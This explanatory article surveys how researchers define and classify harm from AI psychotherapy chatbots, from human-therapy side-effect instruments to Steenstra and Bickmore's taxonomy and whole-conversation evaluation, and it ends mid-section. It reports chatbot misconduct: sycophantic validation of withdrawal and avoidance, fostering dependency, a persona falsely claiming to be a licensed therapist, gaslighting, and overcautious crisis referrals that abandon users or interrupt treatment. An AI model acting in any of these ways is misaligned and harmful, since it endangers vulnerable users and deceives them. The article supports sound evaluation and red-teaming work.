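# Risk taxonomies and whole-conversation safety evaluation for AI psychotherapy agents

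## What counts as harm in therapy, human or automated?

An AI psychotherapy agent is a chatbot that acts as a therapist. A company may have built it for that purpose, a user may have prompted it to play the part, or people may just bring their troubles to it. Most such agents now run on large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce text. Safety researchers draw up risk taxonomies, or organized lists of the ways an agent can hurt its user, and then test agents against them, increasingly over whole conversations. Both the taxonomies and the tests depend on what counts as harm when the treatment consists of talking, an older question that psychotherapy research has never fully settled.

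### The systems and their users

Chatbots that imitate therapists go back to ELIZA, a 1960s program that followed hand-written rules. Today people use three kinds of system. General-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, answer questions on any subject, and their makers did not design or validate them for psychological treatment. Character platforms, such as Character.AI, let users talk to invented personas, some of which pose as clinicians. *A Risk Taxonomy for Evaluating AI-Powered Psychotherapy Agents* (Steenstra and Bickmore, 2025) mentions one such persona that falsely claimed several years' experience as a licensed therapist, in a case that ended with a teenager's death. Purpose-built products have a therapeutic method written into their instructions or training.

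A language model writes a reply one word or piece of a word at a time, computing at each step what is likely to come next given the conversation so far. The conversation includes the chatbot's own earlier replies, so what it wrote near the start can still affect what it writes an hour later.

*Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that roughly 13 to 17 million adults and 5.4 million young people in the United States used general-purpose models for their mental health in 2025. Where professional care is scarce, chatbots may already reach nearly as many people as clinicians do. In a survey of 2,000 people in wartime Ukraine, cited in *AI Agents Are Coming* (Schuster, Plessen and colleagues), 2.8% had turned to a language model for psychological support and 3.9% had consulted a psychologist or psychiatrist. Steenstra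 and colleagues note that people often rate the models' replies as more empathic than human ones in comparable settings. This helps explain the uptake, but a reply that feels kind can still do harm.

### Unwanted events, adverse reactions and malpractice

Psychotherapy researchers separate what happens to a patient during therapy from what the therapy caused. Schermuly-Haupt, Linden and Rush (2018), in *Unwanted Events and Side Effects in Cognitive Behavior Therapy*, set out the procedure in three steps. The assessor first records every *unwanted event*, meaning anything burdensome that occurs while the patient is in treatment, whatever its origin. The assessor then judges whether the treatment brought the event about. If it did, the last step is to ask whether the therapist was treating the patient correctly. Harm from correct treatment is an *adverse treatment reaction*, the equivalent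 of a drug's side effect. Harm from mistaken or unethical treatment is a *malpractice reaction*. (Usage varies a little: Schermuly-Haupt and colleagues apply "adverse treatment reaction" to anything the therapy caused and keep "side effect" for the narrower class, while Steenstra and Bickmore use the first term in the narrow sense.)

The second step is often guesswork. Von der Gönna's *Psychotherapy can also have side effects* reports an example from Jenny Rosendahl, a researcher at Jena University Hospital, in which a patient's relationship breaks up during therapy. The therapy may have given the patient the confidence to leave, or the relationship may have been failing all along.

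The third step is also awkward with a chatbot. Cognitive behavior therapy is a structured treatment that works on unhelpful thoughts and habits. A therapist who offers it follows a known method, and a supervisor can check a recording against that method. Someone who tells a general-purpose assistant about a bad week has not started any defined treatment. If that person gets worse, there is no agreed standard for deciding whether the chatbot applied a sound technique with a painful side effect or made a mistake.

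Two instruments put these definitions to work, one through the therapist and one through the patient.

Therapists can use the Unwanted Event to Adverse Treatment Reaction (UE-ATR) checklist to look for problems in 17 areas, including new symptoms, worsening of old ones, family strains, trouble at work and stigma. One area covers both dependency and a "very good" relationship with the therapist, which is relevant to an AI companion available at any hour. For each event, the therapist rates how far the therapy was responsible, on a five-point scale from "definitely unrelated" to "definitely related", and then rates the event's severity and duration.

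Schermuly-Haupt and colleagues tried the checklist on 100 cognitive behavior therapists in Germany, each of whom described one current patient who had completed at least ten sessions. Before going through it, 74 of the therapists could recall no unwanted events. With the checklist, the full group reported 372 events, affecting 98 patients. In 43 patients, at least one event was "definitely related" to the therapy. These were closely supervised treatments with no sign of gross misconduct, so the researchers counted all such events as side effects. Most were passing distress, but one man became suicidal for some days after an intense exposure exercise. If trained therapists overlook this much until prompted, a chatbot's operator who waits for complaints will probably overlook more.

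Patients fill in the Negative Effects Questionnaire (NEQ) themselves. *Negative Effects of Psychological Treatments* (Rozental, Kottorp and colleagues, 2016) started with 60 statements and kept 32, such as "I felt more worried". For each one, patients mark whether it happened, how badly it affected them on a scale from 0 to 4, and whether the treatment or other circumstances probably caused it. Statistical analysis sorted the statements into six groups: symptoms, poor quality of treatment, dependency, stigma, hopelessness and a sense of failure. Among 653 respondents, the most common complaints were unpleasant memories coming back (38.4%), more stress (37.7%) and more anxiety (37.2%). The complaint that the treatment was poor had the highest average severity rating.

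Those percentages can't be generalized to the average patient. Of the respondents, 464 had answered a newspaper article or radio program about the negative effects of therapy, so people with something to report were likely to come forward. The other 189 had followed a self-help treatment for social anxiety on their phones, so Rozental and colleagues' first test of the questionnaire already included people treated digitally.

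Steenstra and colleagues consider it essential to adapt both instruments for AI. The NEQ is easier to adapt because a chatbot's user can fill it in. The UE-ATR requires a professional who knows the patient and can judge what caused an unwanted event, and a person using a chatbot alone has no such professional.

### Why the estimates run from 3% to over 50%

Steenstra and Bickmore cite estimates of unwanted effects in human therapy that range from 3% to over 50%, and attribute the range to differences in definition and method. The definition affects the estimate even within single studies. In *Negative effects of psychotherapy*, Strauss, Gawlytta and colleagues (2021) drew a random sample of the German population and held telephone interviews with 244 people who were in therapy or had been within the past six years. They also cite a far larger survey of patients in England and Wales that counted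 only lasting harm.

| Source | Who reported | What counted | Share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schermuly-Haupt and colleagues | Therapists | Any unwanted event | 98% |
| Same patients | Therapists | Event definitely related to therapy | 43% |
| Same patients | Therapists | Such an event, expected to persist | 5% |
| Strauss and colleagues | Patients | Any negative effect | 83.2% |
| Same patients | Patients | Effect that the patient blamed on therapy | 56.6% |
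| England and Wales survey, cited by Strauss and colleagues | Patients | Lasting negative effect | 5.2% |

The rate of harm among the same 100 German patients is 98% if it counts everything bad that happened, 43% if it counts only what the therapy definitely caused, and 5% if it counts only the lasting effects among those. The two studies that counted lasting effects found similar rates, although one relied on therapists in three clinics and the other on 14,587 patients. Michael Linden, who devised the UE-ATR, similarly told The Carlat Report that detailed assessments find some burden in every patient and serious or lasting effects in about one in ten.

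The kind of patient also affects how often negative effects are reported. *Negative Effects of a Multimodal Inpatient CBASP Program* studied inpatients with chronic, treatment-resistant depression and found that 92.3% reported at least one negative effect.

There is no firm rate of harm in human therapy to compare a chatbot with. Many therapy trials never recorded harm properly. *No pain, no gain revisited* (Verkooyen, Broers and Dandachi-FitzGerald, 2024) cites a review of 132 trials in which only 28 included any information on adverse events, although more recent trials do better. It also cites an estimate that 5 to 10% of adult patients in trials end treatment worse off than they began, but adds that nobody knows how many of them would have got worse without treatment.

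### When distress is part of the treatment

Deciding which unwanted events count as harm is harder than recording them, because good therapy can hurt for a while. Steenstra and Bickmore interviewed ten practicing psychologists and a malpractice lawyer, who described patients "feeling a little worse before you feel better". The interviewees placed harm on a spectrum, with "bruises" such as feeling misunderstood or judged at the mild end, and "cuts" such as worse symptoms, a broken relationship with the therapist or an early exit from treatment further along. They said some harm surfaces only later, when the patient goes over the session alone.

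The standard example is exposure therapy, a treatment for phobias in which the patient faces the feared thing in planned steps. Verkooyen and colleagues describe the resulting anxiety as a necessary part of the treatment, since the patient learns by going through it that the fear was mistaken. They still class it as a side effect; a treatment that worked as well without the anxiety would be better.

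A rise in a patient's anxiety can accompany either progress or harm, depending on what caused it. Suppose a woman with panic attacks has stopped taking the bus, and her anxiety, which she rates every evening from 1 to 10, rises in one day from 4 to 7. She may have ridden the bus that afternoon, as she and her therapist had planned, and stayed on while her fear peaked and then eased before her stop. Or she may have spent the afternoon with a chatbot, going over everything that could go wrong on a bus, while it agreed that each fear made sense and that staying home was a good way to look after herself. The bus ride was progress even though her rating rose, while the chat harmed her by giving her one more reason never to ride again.

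To tell the two apart, an observer needs to know what the patient had agreed to, how the therapist or chatbot responded to her fear, and what she did the following week. What she had agreed to is part of the *therapeutic alliance*, which consists of the bond between patient and therapist and their agreement on the goals of therapy and the tasks for reaching them. Steenstra and colleagues describe the alliance as one of the strongest predictors of how therapy turns out. In the German telephone survey, Strauss and colleagues found that patients who rated the relationship more highly reported fewer negative effects from therapy (a correlation of −0.38). The survey doesn't show which came first, since a bad experience may also damage the relationship.

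It is uncertain whether distress during therapy predicts a poor outcome. Verkooyen and colleagues followed 80 Dutch outpatients with mild to moderate problems and found that negative experiences halfway through treatment did not predict symptoms at the end, after adjusting for initial severity and demographics. This is mildly reassuring at best, because the clinic did not take people at acute risk of suicide and only one of the 80 patients got clearly worse, which left little harm to predict. They also describe an earlier pilot study of 50 inpatients with chronic depression that did find a link. Patients who recalled a temporary worsening during treatment were less likely to recover. However, they gave their accounts 6 to 12 months after discharge, and people who are still depressed may remember their treatment more negatively.

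Researchers running clinical trials get around some of these difficulties by writing down beforehand which distress they expect, then examining anything else that occurs. The protocol *Narrative exposure therapy in early intervention in psychosis services (NETp)*, for a trial of trauma treatment, lists temporary mild distress at the start of therapy and during exposure as expected, and requires the team to grade every adverse event for severity, seriousness, cause and expectedness. Chatbot evaluators could do the same, but only for an agent with a declared treatment plan.

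### Single replies and whole conversations

Much safety testing of language models looks at only one reply. A turn is one user message and the chatbot's reply. In a *single-turn test*, the tester sends a fixed message and scores the reply. In a *multi-turn test*, the tester scores the chatbot's behavior over a conversation of several turns. Single-turn tests are easy to run and repeat, and they can catch a flagrant failure such as a cheerful reply to a plain statement of suicidal intent.

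Reviewing a chatbot's replies one at a time can miss harm that builds over a conversation, as in this invented example. A man writes that he skipped dinner with friends because he was worn out, and the chatbot replies that rest is important and he need not feel guilty. He writes that he has stopped answering his sister's calls because she only lectures him, and the chatbot replies that he is allowed to protect his energy. He writes that this is the one place where nobody judges him, and the chatbot replies that it is glad to be here whenever he needs it. A reviewer who saw any one of these replies alone would probably pass it. But over three turns, the chatbot has approved his withdrawal from his friends and then his family, and has offered itself in their place.

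A tester could paste the first two turns in front of the third message and score only the last reply. That helps somewhat, but the earlier replies are then scripted, and the chatbot under test might have steered the man elsewhere at the start. Scoring a reply on its own can also overstate harm, because a clumsy reply may do no lasting damage if the chatbot responds to the user's reaction and repairs the misunderstanding in the next turn, as good therapists do.

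Steenstra and colleagues argue that single-turn methods inevitably miss the gravest risks, which build up unseen and surface as dropout or suicide after the session ends. Schuster and colleagues also want evaluators to move from static knowledge tests to live dialogue, and they distinguish coherence within one session (a single continuous conversation) from coherence over weeks of treatment. A multi-turn test that stops after one session is still short by the standards of research on human therapy. Schermuly-Haupt and colleagues asked about side effects only after ten sessions, reasoning that these take time to appear, and the therapists in their study reported more side effects the longer a treatment had lasted.

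## How is a risk taxonomy for AI therapists built?

Anyone who scores a whole conversation for safety needs a list of what to look for. Steenstra and Bickmore of Northeastern University drew one up for AI psychotherapy agents in 2025. They drafted it from published research, consulted a panel of experts on the draft, and revised it. In 2026 they and three colleagues reorganized the list for automated tests. Some of the choices they made determine which harms a test can find.

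### The draft and the interviews

The draft grew out of research on harm in human psychotherapy. Steenstra's undated review of that research, *AI Psychotherapy*, describes several findings that reappear in the taxonomy. One team analyzed patients' own accounts and traced harm to rigid, controlling or blaming therapists and to unrepaired ruptures in the relationship. Another team asked patients about risky developments in their therapy and found that dependency and isolation formed one of the main dimensions. Steenstra also lists eight questionnaires and checklists for negative effects, including the NEQ and the UE-ATR, and cites a criticism that many such instruments lack clear definitions, are impractical or work only at the end of treatment. Instruments that work only at the end can't help a tester catch harm while it is building.

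Steenstra and Bickmore then asked their 11 interviewees, the ten psychologists and the malpractice lawyer, about risk in human therapy, how an AI therapist might fail, and the draft. They sorted the answers into six themes, including the spectrum of harm from "bruises" to "cuts".

The experts attributed risk to both the therapist and the patient. Therapists harm patients through incompetence, ethical breaches, bias, distraction, burnout and poor technique, such as leading questions, dismissive replies or too much reassurance. The main protection is trust, because a patient who trusts the therapist will stay long enough for the two of them to repair a mistake. Patients differ in their history, level of hopelessness, home life and support, so the same remark may hurt one patient but not another.

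Another theme was how therapists notice danger. They watch the patient from moment to moment, reading posture, facial expression and tone of voice along with the words. They still miss things because patients hide their feelings and because their intentions change. Many interviewees considered therapy by text message especially risky because it removes most of these cues.

Most of them also thought that an AI therapist would heighten the risks of human therapy, since it can't see or hear the patient. But they saw advantages too, such as constant availability and users who might feel less judged. They often rated AI as potentially better than a human therapist working by text, who also can't see or hear the patient and processes information more slowly. The study didn't test these expectations.

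The last theme was the draft itself, which the experts called a "good start" but said left out trauma and abuse. They wanted it to include the patient's surroundings and the timeline of symptoms, and to be based on established clinical tools. They also doubted that any set of categories could adequately capture individual differences.

Steenstra and Bickmore made three changes in response. They tied the patient factors to DSM-5, the manual American clinicians use to diagnose mental disorders. They modeled the risk categories on the NEQ and the UE-ATR. They also decided to compare each patient with their own *baseline*, meaning their usual or starting state, rather than with a fixed standard.

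The baseline is the most useful of these ideas. Suppose two people both rate their hopelessness at 6 out of 10, but one has been at 7 for years and the other was at 2 last week. A fixed cutoff would treat them alike, while a comparison with their baselines would show that the second person has got much worse. However, someone who has been at 7 for years may be in serious danger, and a measure of change won't show it. A chatbot also has no baseline for a new user except their state on arrival, which may be unusually bad.

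The revision only partly met the experts' other requests. The published taxonomy has an entry for intrusive trauma symptoms but none for abuse, and it contains very little about the patient's surroundings.

### The 2025 version

The taxonomy has two main categories. *Immediate risk* covers three emergencies: imminent harm to oneself, imminent harm to someone else, and severe psychological decompensation, which is a rapid breakdown in mental functioning. A person in acute psychosis who has lost touch with reality would be an example. An evaluator identifies these emergencies from what the patient writes, and then checks whether the agent follows a four-step crisis plan:

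1. **Assess.** The agent asks direct questions, such as whether the user is thinking about suicide right now and has a plan.
2. **De-escalate.** The agent asks the user to move away from the source of danger, or to find someone nearby who can help, and to write back once they are safe for the moment.
3. **Recommend emergency services.** The agent tells the user to call 911 or, where it fits, 988, the American crisis line. For a psychological breakdown it can also recommend an emergency room.
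4. **Request human consultation.** The agent alerts a human supervisor.

The last two steps are forms of *crisis escalation*, moving a user in danger toward emergency services, a crisis line or another person. The plan suits a supervised clinical product in the United States. When someone confides in a general-purpose assistant at home, there is usually no supervisor for the assistant to alert, and Steenstra and Bickmore qualify that step with "if applicable".

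*Potential risk* covers problems that develop more slowly. It has four subcategories, each with a list of indicators that an evaluator rates from 1 (low) to 10 (high).

| Subcategory of potential risk | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Worse symptoms, new symptoms or harmful coping | 25 | Hopelessness, anxiety, psychotic-like experiences, urges to self-injure, avoidance |
| Destabilization or feeling overwhelmed | 16 | Feeling stuck, confusion, panic, wanting to end the session |
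| Damage to the therapeutic alliance | 16 | Mistrust, feeling judged, clinginess, idealizing the therapist |
| Reduced engagement or risk of quitting | 10 | Belief that therapy isn't helping, withdrawal, loss of motivation |

That makes 67 entries, although some states appear more than once, such as hopelessness, which is in three of the four lists. An arrow beside each entry shows whether a rise or a fall should cause concern. It points down only for collaboration, motivation and adherence to treatment.

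An evaluator also has to know how large a change matters. Steenstra and Bickmore suggest that a change of more than one point from baseline could indicate higher risk, but they offer this as a stopgap and leave evidence-based thresholds to future work. They also advise tracking each indicator within and across sessions, since a steady loss of motivation over weeks is a stronger sign that a patient will quit than one low rating.

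The one-point rule would raise many false alarms. If each of the 67 entries had a 5% chance of shifting by two points at random, an average comparison would produce about three flags. Successful treatment would produce more. For the woman with panic attacks, the rule flags the planned bus ride as well as the harmful chat. To set a better threshold, researchers would have to measure how much the ratings vary when nothing is wrong and how large a change tends to come before real harm.

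### The 2026 version

In 2026, Steenstra and colleagues recorded changes in the patient's state as continuous measurements rather than applying a threshold. They leave the interpretation to readers because a temporary rise in distress may be part of the treatment. This avoids an arbitrary cutoff, but readers must then decide which changes matter, with no more evidence than the researchers had.

They call the new version an ontology, meaning a classification that also specifies how its entries relate to each other. Half of it covers *quality of care*, on the reasoning that an agent can avoid every mistake and still fail to help. The three parts of quality are the patient's progress, the therapeutic alliance, and *treatment fidelity*, which is how closely the agent follows the method it is supposed to deliver.

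The other half concerns risk. *Acute crises* is the new name for immediate risks, with the same three emergencies and four-step plan. Potential risk is now divided into *warning signs*, which are changes in the patient's inner state that may come before harm, and *adverse outcomes*, which are harmful events in the patient's life after a session.

The researchers track ten warning signs, each on a scale from 1 to 5, and name the adverse outcomes each sign should help predict. They chose these signs for people with alcohol use disorder, the diagnosis for problem drinking that a person can't control.

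| Warning sign | Meaning | Linked adverse outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness | Belief that the suffering will never end | Suicidal thoughts, suicide attempt, suicide, self-injury, neglect of duties, dropout, damaged relationships |
| Perceived burdensomeness | Belief that one is a burden on others | Suicidal thoughts, suicide attempt, suicide |
| Thwarted belongingness | Feeling cut off from other people | Suicidal thoughts, suicide attempt, suicide, damaged relationships |
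| Negative core beliefs | Fixed ideas such as "I am a failure" | Self-injury, shame and stigma, damaged relationships |
| Distress tolerance | Ability to bear bad feelings without acting on impulse | Self-injury |
| Craving | Strong urge to drink | Relapse, alcohol-seeking |
| Preoccupation with use | Intrusive thoughts about alcohol | Relapse, alcohol-seeking |
| Self-efficacy | Belief that one can stay sober and cope with triggers | Dropout |
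| Motivation | Drive to take part in therapy and change | Dropout |
| Ambivalence about change | Conflict between changing and staying the same | Dropout |

Low scores for distress tolerance, self-efficacy and motivation are worrying. Ambivalence is harder to interpret. A drinker who has never considered stopping becomes more ambivalent when he starts to consider it, which most therapists would welcome.

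An evaluator looks for adverse outcomes in the week after each session. For each one, the patient says how much it was due to the therapist, the treatment in general, their own actions or outside circumstances. This resembles the causal rating in the UE-ATR, except that the patient makes the judgment instead of a clinician. In the study, language models simulate the patients and generate both the events and the explanations.

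The 2025 version put suicidal thoughts and a wish to quit therapy in the same lists as anxiety and confusion. The taxonomy now measures signs, such as hopelessness, separately from outcomes, such as a suicide attempt, so a researcher with enough data could check whether hopelessness predicts suicide attempts. The distinction is still imperfect, since suicidal thoughts and shame are inner states but count as outcomes.

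The 2025 version of the taxonomy treated clinginess and idealizing the therapist as damage to the alliance, but the 2026 version drops these indicators. It measures the alliance under quality of care, where a strong bond is a good result, and none of its warning signs or outcomes covers dependence on the therapist. A user who becomes attached to a chatbot and stops seeing friends could therefore score well on the alliance, and the harm would appear only if an evaluator recorded the isolation as a damaged relationship. The taxonomy drew on the NEQ and the UE-ATR, which both include dependency, so leaving it out is a step back.

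The taxonomy has a similar gap for psychosis. It lists losing touch with reality as one of the three acute crises but includes no warning signs for it, although the 2025 list had entries for psychotic-like experiences and distorted perception.

### Classifying a case

An invented patient shows how the parts fit together. Martin is 46 and stopped drinking two months ago. A chatbot gives him weekly sessions of motivational interviewing, a counseling style that draws out the patient's own reasons to change. In the second session, he writes that his wife is tired of worrying about him. The chatbot replies that her exhaustion makes sense because living with a drinker is hard on a family. Martin writes that his family would have an easier time without him. The chatbot replies that he seems to feel he is a burden on them, and asks about his goals for the week.

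The evaluator first checks for an acute crisis. Martin's remark is alarming, but it does not meet the definition because he has not stated a clear intention or a plan to kill himself. The evaluator therefore records no crisis and does not score the chatbot on the four-step plan.

Martin's warning signs worsen over the session. His perceived burdensomeness and hopelessness each rise from 2 to 4, his preoccupation with alcohol rises from 2 to 3, and his self-efficacy falls from 4 to 3. Burdensomeness and hopelessness are two of the three signs linked to suicide. The evaluator logs these changes but doesn't label any of them as harm.

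The evaluator then looks at the following week. Martin buys a bottle of whisky and hides it in the garage, which counts as alcohol-seeking. On Thursday he drinks half of it, which counts as a relapse. He has no suicidal thoughts. When asked for the cause, he blames mostly himself, but also partly the chatbot for agreeing that he was wearing his wife out.

Quality of care is mixed. Martin's recovery score is lower before the third session than before the second. But he rates the alliance highly because he felt the chatbot understood him. The chatbot's fidelity score is also decent, since reflecting a patient's feelings back is a standard technique in motivational interviewing.

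The resulting profile has two adverse outcomes, a marked rise in two signs of suicide risk, no acute crisis and a good alliance. A single score for the conversation would have hidden most of this. The profile doesn't show whether the chatbot caused the relapse, because the trouble with his wife might have caused it alone.

Martin's case also exposes a weakness in the crisis plan. Asking is the usual way to find out whether such a remark means suicidal intent, and it is the plan's first step. But the evaluator applies the plan only after detecting a crisis, so a chatbot that never follows up a veiled remark can go through the whole session without failing the crisis test.

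### Where the categories are weakest

The opposite error, treating something as a crisis when it isn't one, also does harm. In a test reported in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model of an earlier generation, was guiding a patient through a traumatic memory when it broke off to recommend crisis services in case the patient felt overwhelmed. The language model that scored the exchange rated this as inappropriate, since strong feelings are expected in that kind of treatment. In the same study, capable language models disagreed 70.8% of the time about whether a scenario called for a crisis response. Steenstra and colleagues apply the crisis plan only when their evaluator has found a crisis, so their method doesn't penalize an agent for a needless alarm.

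The links between warning signs and outcomes have stronger support, but it comes from research on people, mostly in settings unrelated to chatbots. For each of the ten signs, Steenstra and colleagues identified an existing clinical questionnaire, such as the Beck Hopelessness Scale. Burdensomeness and belongingness come from the interpersonal theory of suicide, which holds that people come to want to die when they feel both cut off from others and a burden on them. According to the theory, a lethal attempt also requires an acquired capability to go through with it, and the ontology has no entry for that capability.

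Research of this kind can identify people at higher risk over months or years, but it doesn't show that a two-point rise in hopelessness during one chat puts somebody in danger. Steenstra and colleagues call the outcomes "causally linked" to the warning signs in one place and "theoretically linked" in another, and the evidence supports only the weaker wording. Some of their choices are also puzzling. For example, they define self-efficacy as the belief that one can stay sober, yet they link it to dropout and not to relapse.

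The simulated sequences of events have some support from clinicians. Nine people with knowledge of treating addiction, six professionals and three graduate students, read records of simulated patients and rated how realistic they were. The highest average rating, 4.27 out of 5, went to the statement that the adverse outcomes and the account of the patient's week made clinical sense. This shows that the sequences are believable, but they may still be rare in real life. The simulation can't show how common they are either, because a language model writes the patient's week after reading the session and the patient's state. Steenstra and colleagues concede that the harm they measure is a proxy, and they present the method as a check to run before people use a system, not as proof that the system is safe.

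They also concede that counting every dropout as an adverse outcome may penalize an agent for dropouts that would have happened anyway. People with milder drinking problems often leave after one or two sessions of motivational interviewing, however good the care is.

Steenstra and colleagues chose alcohol use disorder because it is a large public health problem and because motivational interviewing has well-tested measures of fidelity. They kept to one condition for experimental control. For any other condition, they say, researchers would have to adapt the warning signs, the outcomes and the questionnaires. They count two signs (craving and preoccupation) and two outcomes (relapse and alcohol-seeking) as additions for people with this disorder. Their definition of self-efficacy also refers to drinking, so more of the taxonomy is specific to alcohol than those four additions.

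A version of the taxonomy for panic disorder would need to include anxiety and avoidance, which were in the 2025 list but are missing from the 2026 one. Without them, an evaluator could hardly detect the harm to the woman whose chatbot talked her out of taking the bus. The structure of crises, signs and outcomes would still apply to her case, but each new condition requires new decisions about what to track, each supported by its own evidence.

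The expert panel is another limitation. Eleven interviews can identify a profession's main concerns, but they can't show how widely clinicians share them, and Steenstra and Bickmore describe only one round. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) used a more formal procedure to build a taxonomy of risks when language models act as clinicians in outpatient care. It combined five existing patient safety frameworks and then ran a modified Delphi process, in which experts judge proposed items over successive rounds to reach agreement. The panel included specialists from primary care, emergency medicine, surgery and psychiatry, and the resulting taxonomy has six domains and 21 risks.

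The taxonomy in *MHSafeEval* (2026) started from the literature and clinical frameworks, as Steenstra and Bickmore's did, but also from counseling dialogues generated by language models. Researchers who read such dialogues while drafting a taxonomy may notice failures specific to chatbots that a psychologist who has only worked with people might not think of. Licensed psychotherapy experts later judged whether each of the paper's categories was clinically meaningful and distinct enough from the others.

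Steenstra and Bickmore planned to validate their taxonomy against expert judgment. The nine reviewers in 2026 partly did this, but they rated the simulated patients, not the categories themselves. Neither group took part as patients. Psychologists can report what they have seen go wrong in their own practice, but they rarely hear from people who quit without explanation, and patients who stay may keep a bad experience to themselves. *From Lived Experience to Insight* (Chandra, Naik and colleagues, 2025) started instead with the experiences of people who use conversational agents.

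## What other ways are there to classify these harms?

Steenstra and colleagues classify harm mostly by what happens to the patient during the session and in the week after it. Other researchers have based their classifications on users' own accounts, the rules that bind human therapists, or the chatbot's role in the harm. These approaches produce different lists of harms, so a conversation can fail on one list and pass on another.

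### Users' own accounts

In the summer of 2024, Chandra and colleagues surveyed 283 adults in the United States who had experienced mental health problems and had felt worse after using a chatbot at least once. Participants described what they had been trying to do, what the chatbot did, how it affected them and how long the effect lasted. The researchers analyzed 290 of these accounts, about 70% of which involved ChatGPT, and sorted their contents into three lists.

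The 19 AI behaviors fall into four groups: harmful or inappropriate content, manipulation, violations of trust, and poor delivery, such as emotional insensitivity or relentless cheerfulness. The 21 psychological impacts include distress, feeling unsupported, social withdrawal, over-reliance on AI, and the worsening of an existing condition. The 15 user contexts cover who the person is (including income and past trauma), their state of mind, and the setting and purpose of the chat.

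Seven people who represent mental health communities then took part in three one-hour workshops. They suggested changes to the lists, chose the pairings of behavior and impact that worried them most, and discussed what the chatbot or the user could have done differently.

To show how the lists connect, the researchers wrote vignettes, short stories composed from several respondents' accounts. In two of them, the same behavior, giving harmful advice, leads to different impacts. When John wants to calm down after an argument with his sister, a chatbot tells him to let his anger out, and he dismisses the advice and trusts the chatbot less. Leah is struggling with her body image, and a chatbot tells her to restrict her diet, which harms her physically. In two other vignettes, different behaviors lead to the same impact. Jane gets a refusal, while Raj's chatbot talks him out of trusting his own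 senses, and both end up feeling that nobody sees them as individuals.

In a longer vignette for the workshops, Alex, who has anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder, asks a chatbot for help, and the story branches depending on its replies. Most safety checks would pass the chatbot's suggestions on two of the paths. On one, it suggests talking to a loved one, without the context that his trauma involves his parents. On the other, it recommends seeing a therapist, which he can't afford.

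Some of the survey accounts describe harm that no reader would have predicted from the transcript. One respondent asked for help with a résumé, and the chatbot left out key information. The frustration set off a depressive episode with days of suicidal thoughts. Another wanted help with alcohol abuse, was directed to a suicide hotline, and felt alienated and foolish for asking. About half of the accounts describe effects that interfered with daily life.

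The survey can't show how common these harms are, because the researchers recruited only people who had been harmed. It also records only the harm that people noticed. This matters most for *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong or the agreement does harm. The taxonomy has an entry for it, "over-accommodation", but the example is a chatbot that kept apologizing and giving new answers to the same question. Someone whose chatbot agrees more smoothly may just feel understood, and so report no harm.

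### Professional codes of conduct

Trained observers can catch some problems that users miss. *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compares chatbots' behavior with the standards of the American Psychological Association (APA) and similar bodies, based on 18 months of work with practitioners.

They drew on two sets of sessions. In the first, seven peer counselors from an online support platform, all trained in cognitive behavior therapy, wrote instructions for language models to deliver that therapy. They then tested the models on themselves in 110 sessions and met weekly to discuss what went wrong. The models were GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and two versions of Claude 3, all long superseded.

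For the second set, the researchers took public transcripts of text sessions between clients and human peer counselors and had a model write the counselor's replies. Three licensed psychologists reviewed 27 of these simulated sessions. The client's messages came from the original transcripts, so they responded to the human counselor rather than the model. Reviewers could therefore identify bad replies in a realistic setting, but not how the model's replies would have affected the client.

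The researchers grouped the practitioners' comments under 41 codes and then merged these into 15 violations with five themes.

| Theme | Violations | Related APA standard |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of contextual adaptation | Rigid use of one method; dismissing the user's lived experience | 2.04, scientific and professional basis for judgments |
| Poor therapeutic collaboration | Overlong replies; imposing solutions; validating unhealthy beliefs; gaslighting | 3.04, avoiding harm; 3.08, exploitative relationships |
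| Deceptive empathy | Phrases such as "I understand"; posing as a companion | None cited by number |
| Unfair discrimination | Gender, cultural and religious bias | 3.01, unfair discrimination |
| Lack of safety and crisis management | Users' knowledge gaps; poor handling of crises; exceeding competence; abandonment | 2.01, boundaries of competence |

In one simulated session, a client felt that her father wished she had never been born. The chatbot told her that she had shared a very significant pain and a heavy burden. The psychologists objected that this reinforced her belief, when a therapist would have helped her question it. In another session, a client wrote that she felt lonely and depressed. The chatbot answered that it could not help and that she should talk to a professional or someone she trusted. One psychologist called this abandonment, because the client had been describing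 rejection and the chatbot rejected her again without giving her a crisis line.

The scheme's main advantage is that it restates vague concerns as breaches of duties the profession already recognizes. However, some of the matches are loose. The standard on exploitative relationships was written for therapists who take advantage of people under their authority, so applying it to a chatbot that writes too much is a stretch. "Knowledge gaps" refers to the fact that people who know little about therapy or language models are less able to spot and correct a bad reply, so it describes users rather than a chatbot's behavior. The study was also qualitative, so it identifies violations without measuring how often they occur.

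### The chatbot's part in the harm

A therapist can harm a patient by insulting him or by agreeing when he insults himself. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) classifies harms by this kind of difference. The study collected 35,390 conversation excerpts that users of Replika, a companion chatbot, had posted on Reddit between 2017 and 2023, and found harmful behavior in 29.3% of them. Users chose which excerpts to post, so this figure is a poor guide to how common harm is in ordinary conversations. The study then sorted the chatbot's involvement into four roles, based on who started the harmful exchange and whether the chatbot was involved directly or indirectly.

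| | Direct involvement | Indirect involvement |
|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot starts it** | Perpetrator: does the harm itself | Instigator: prompts the user to do it |
| **User starts it** | Facilitator: actively helps | Enabler: endorses it or lets it pass |

*MHSafeEval* adapts these roles to therapy in a taxonomy called R-MHSafe, which combines each role with seven categories of harm: toxic language, nonfactual statements, gaslighting, invalidation, blaming, overpathologizing (treating normal feelings as a disorder) and dependency induction. Each of the 28 combinations has its own definition and severity scale.

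Suppose a user writes that she feels safer talking to the chatbot than to anyone else. A chatbot acting as a perpetrator of dependency replies that it is the only one who truly understands her. An instigator asks whether she could really cope if they stopped talking. If she says she has decided to rely on the chatbot alone, a facilitator encourages the plan and an enabler raises no objection.

The axes are harder to apply than their definitions suggest. In discussing its results, *MHSafeEval* calls perpetrator and instigator direct roles and facilitator and enabler indirect ones, which would merge the two distinctions into one. It can also be hard to tell who initiated harm that developed over several turns.

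### Searching for each kind of harm

The taxonomy comes with an automated search, also called MHSafeEval, which looks for a conversation that shows each of the 28 combinations:

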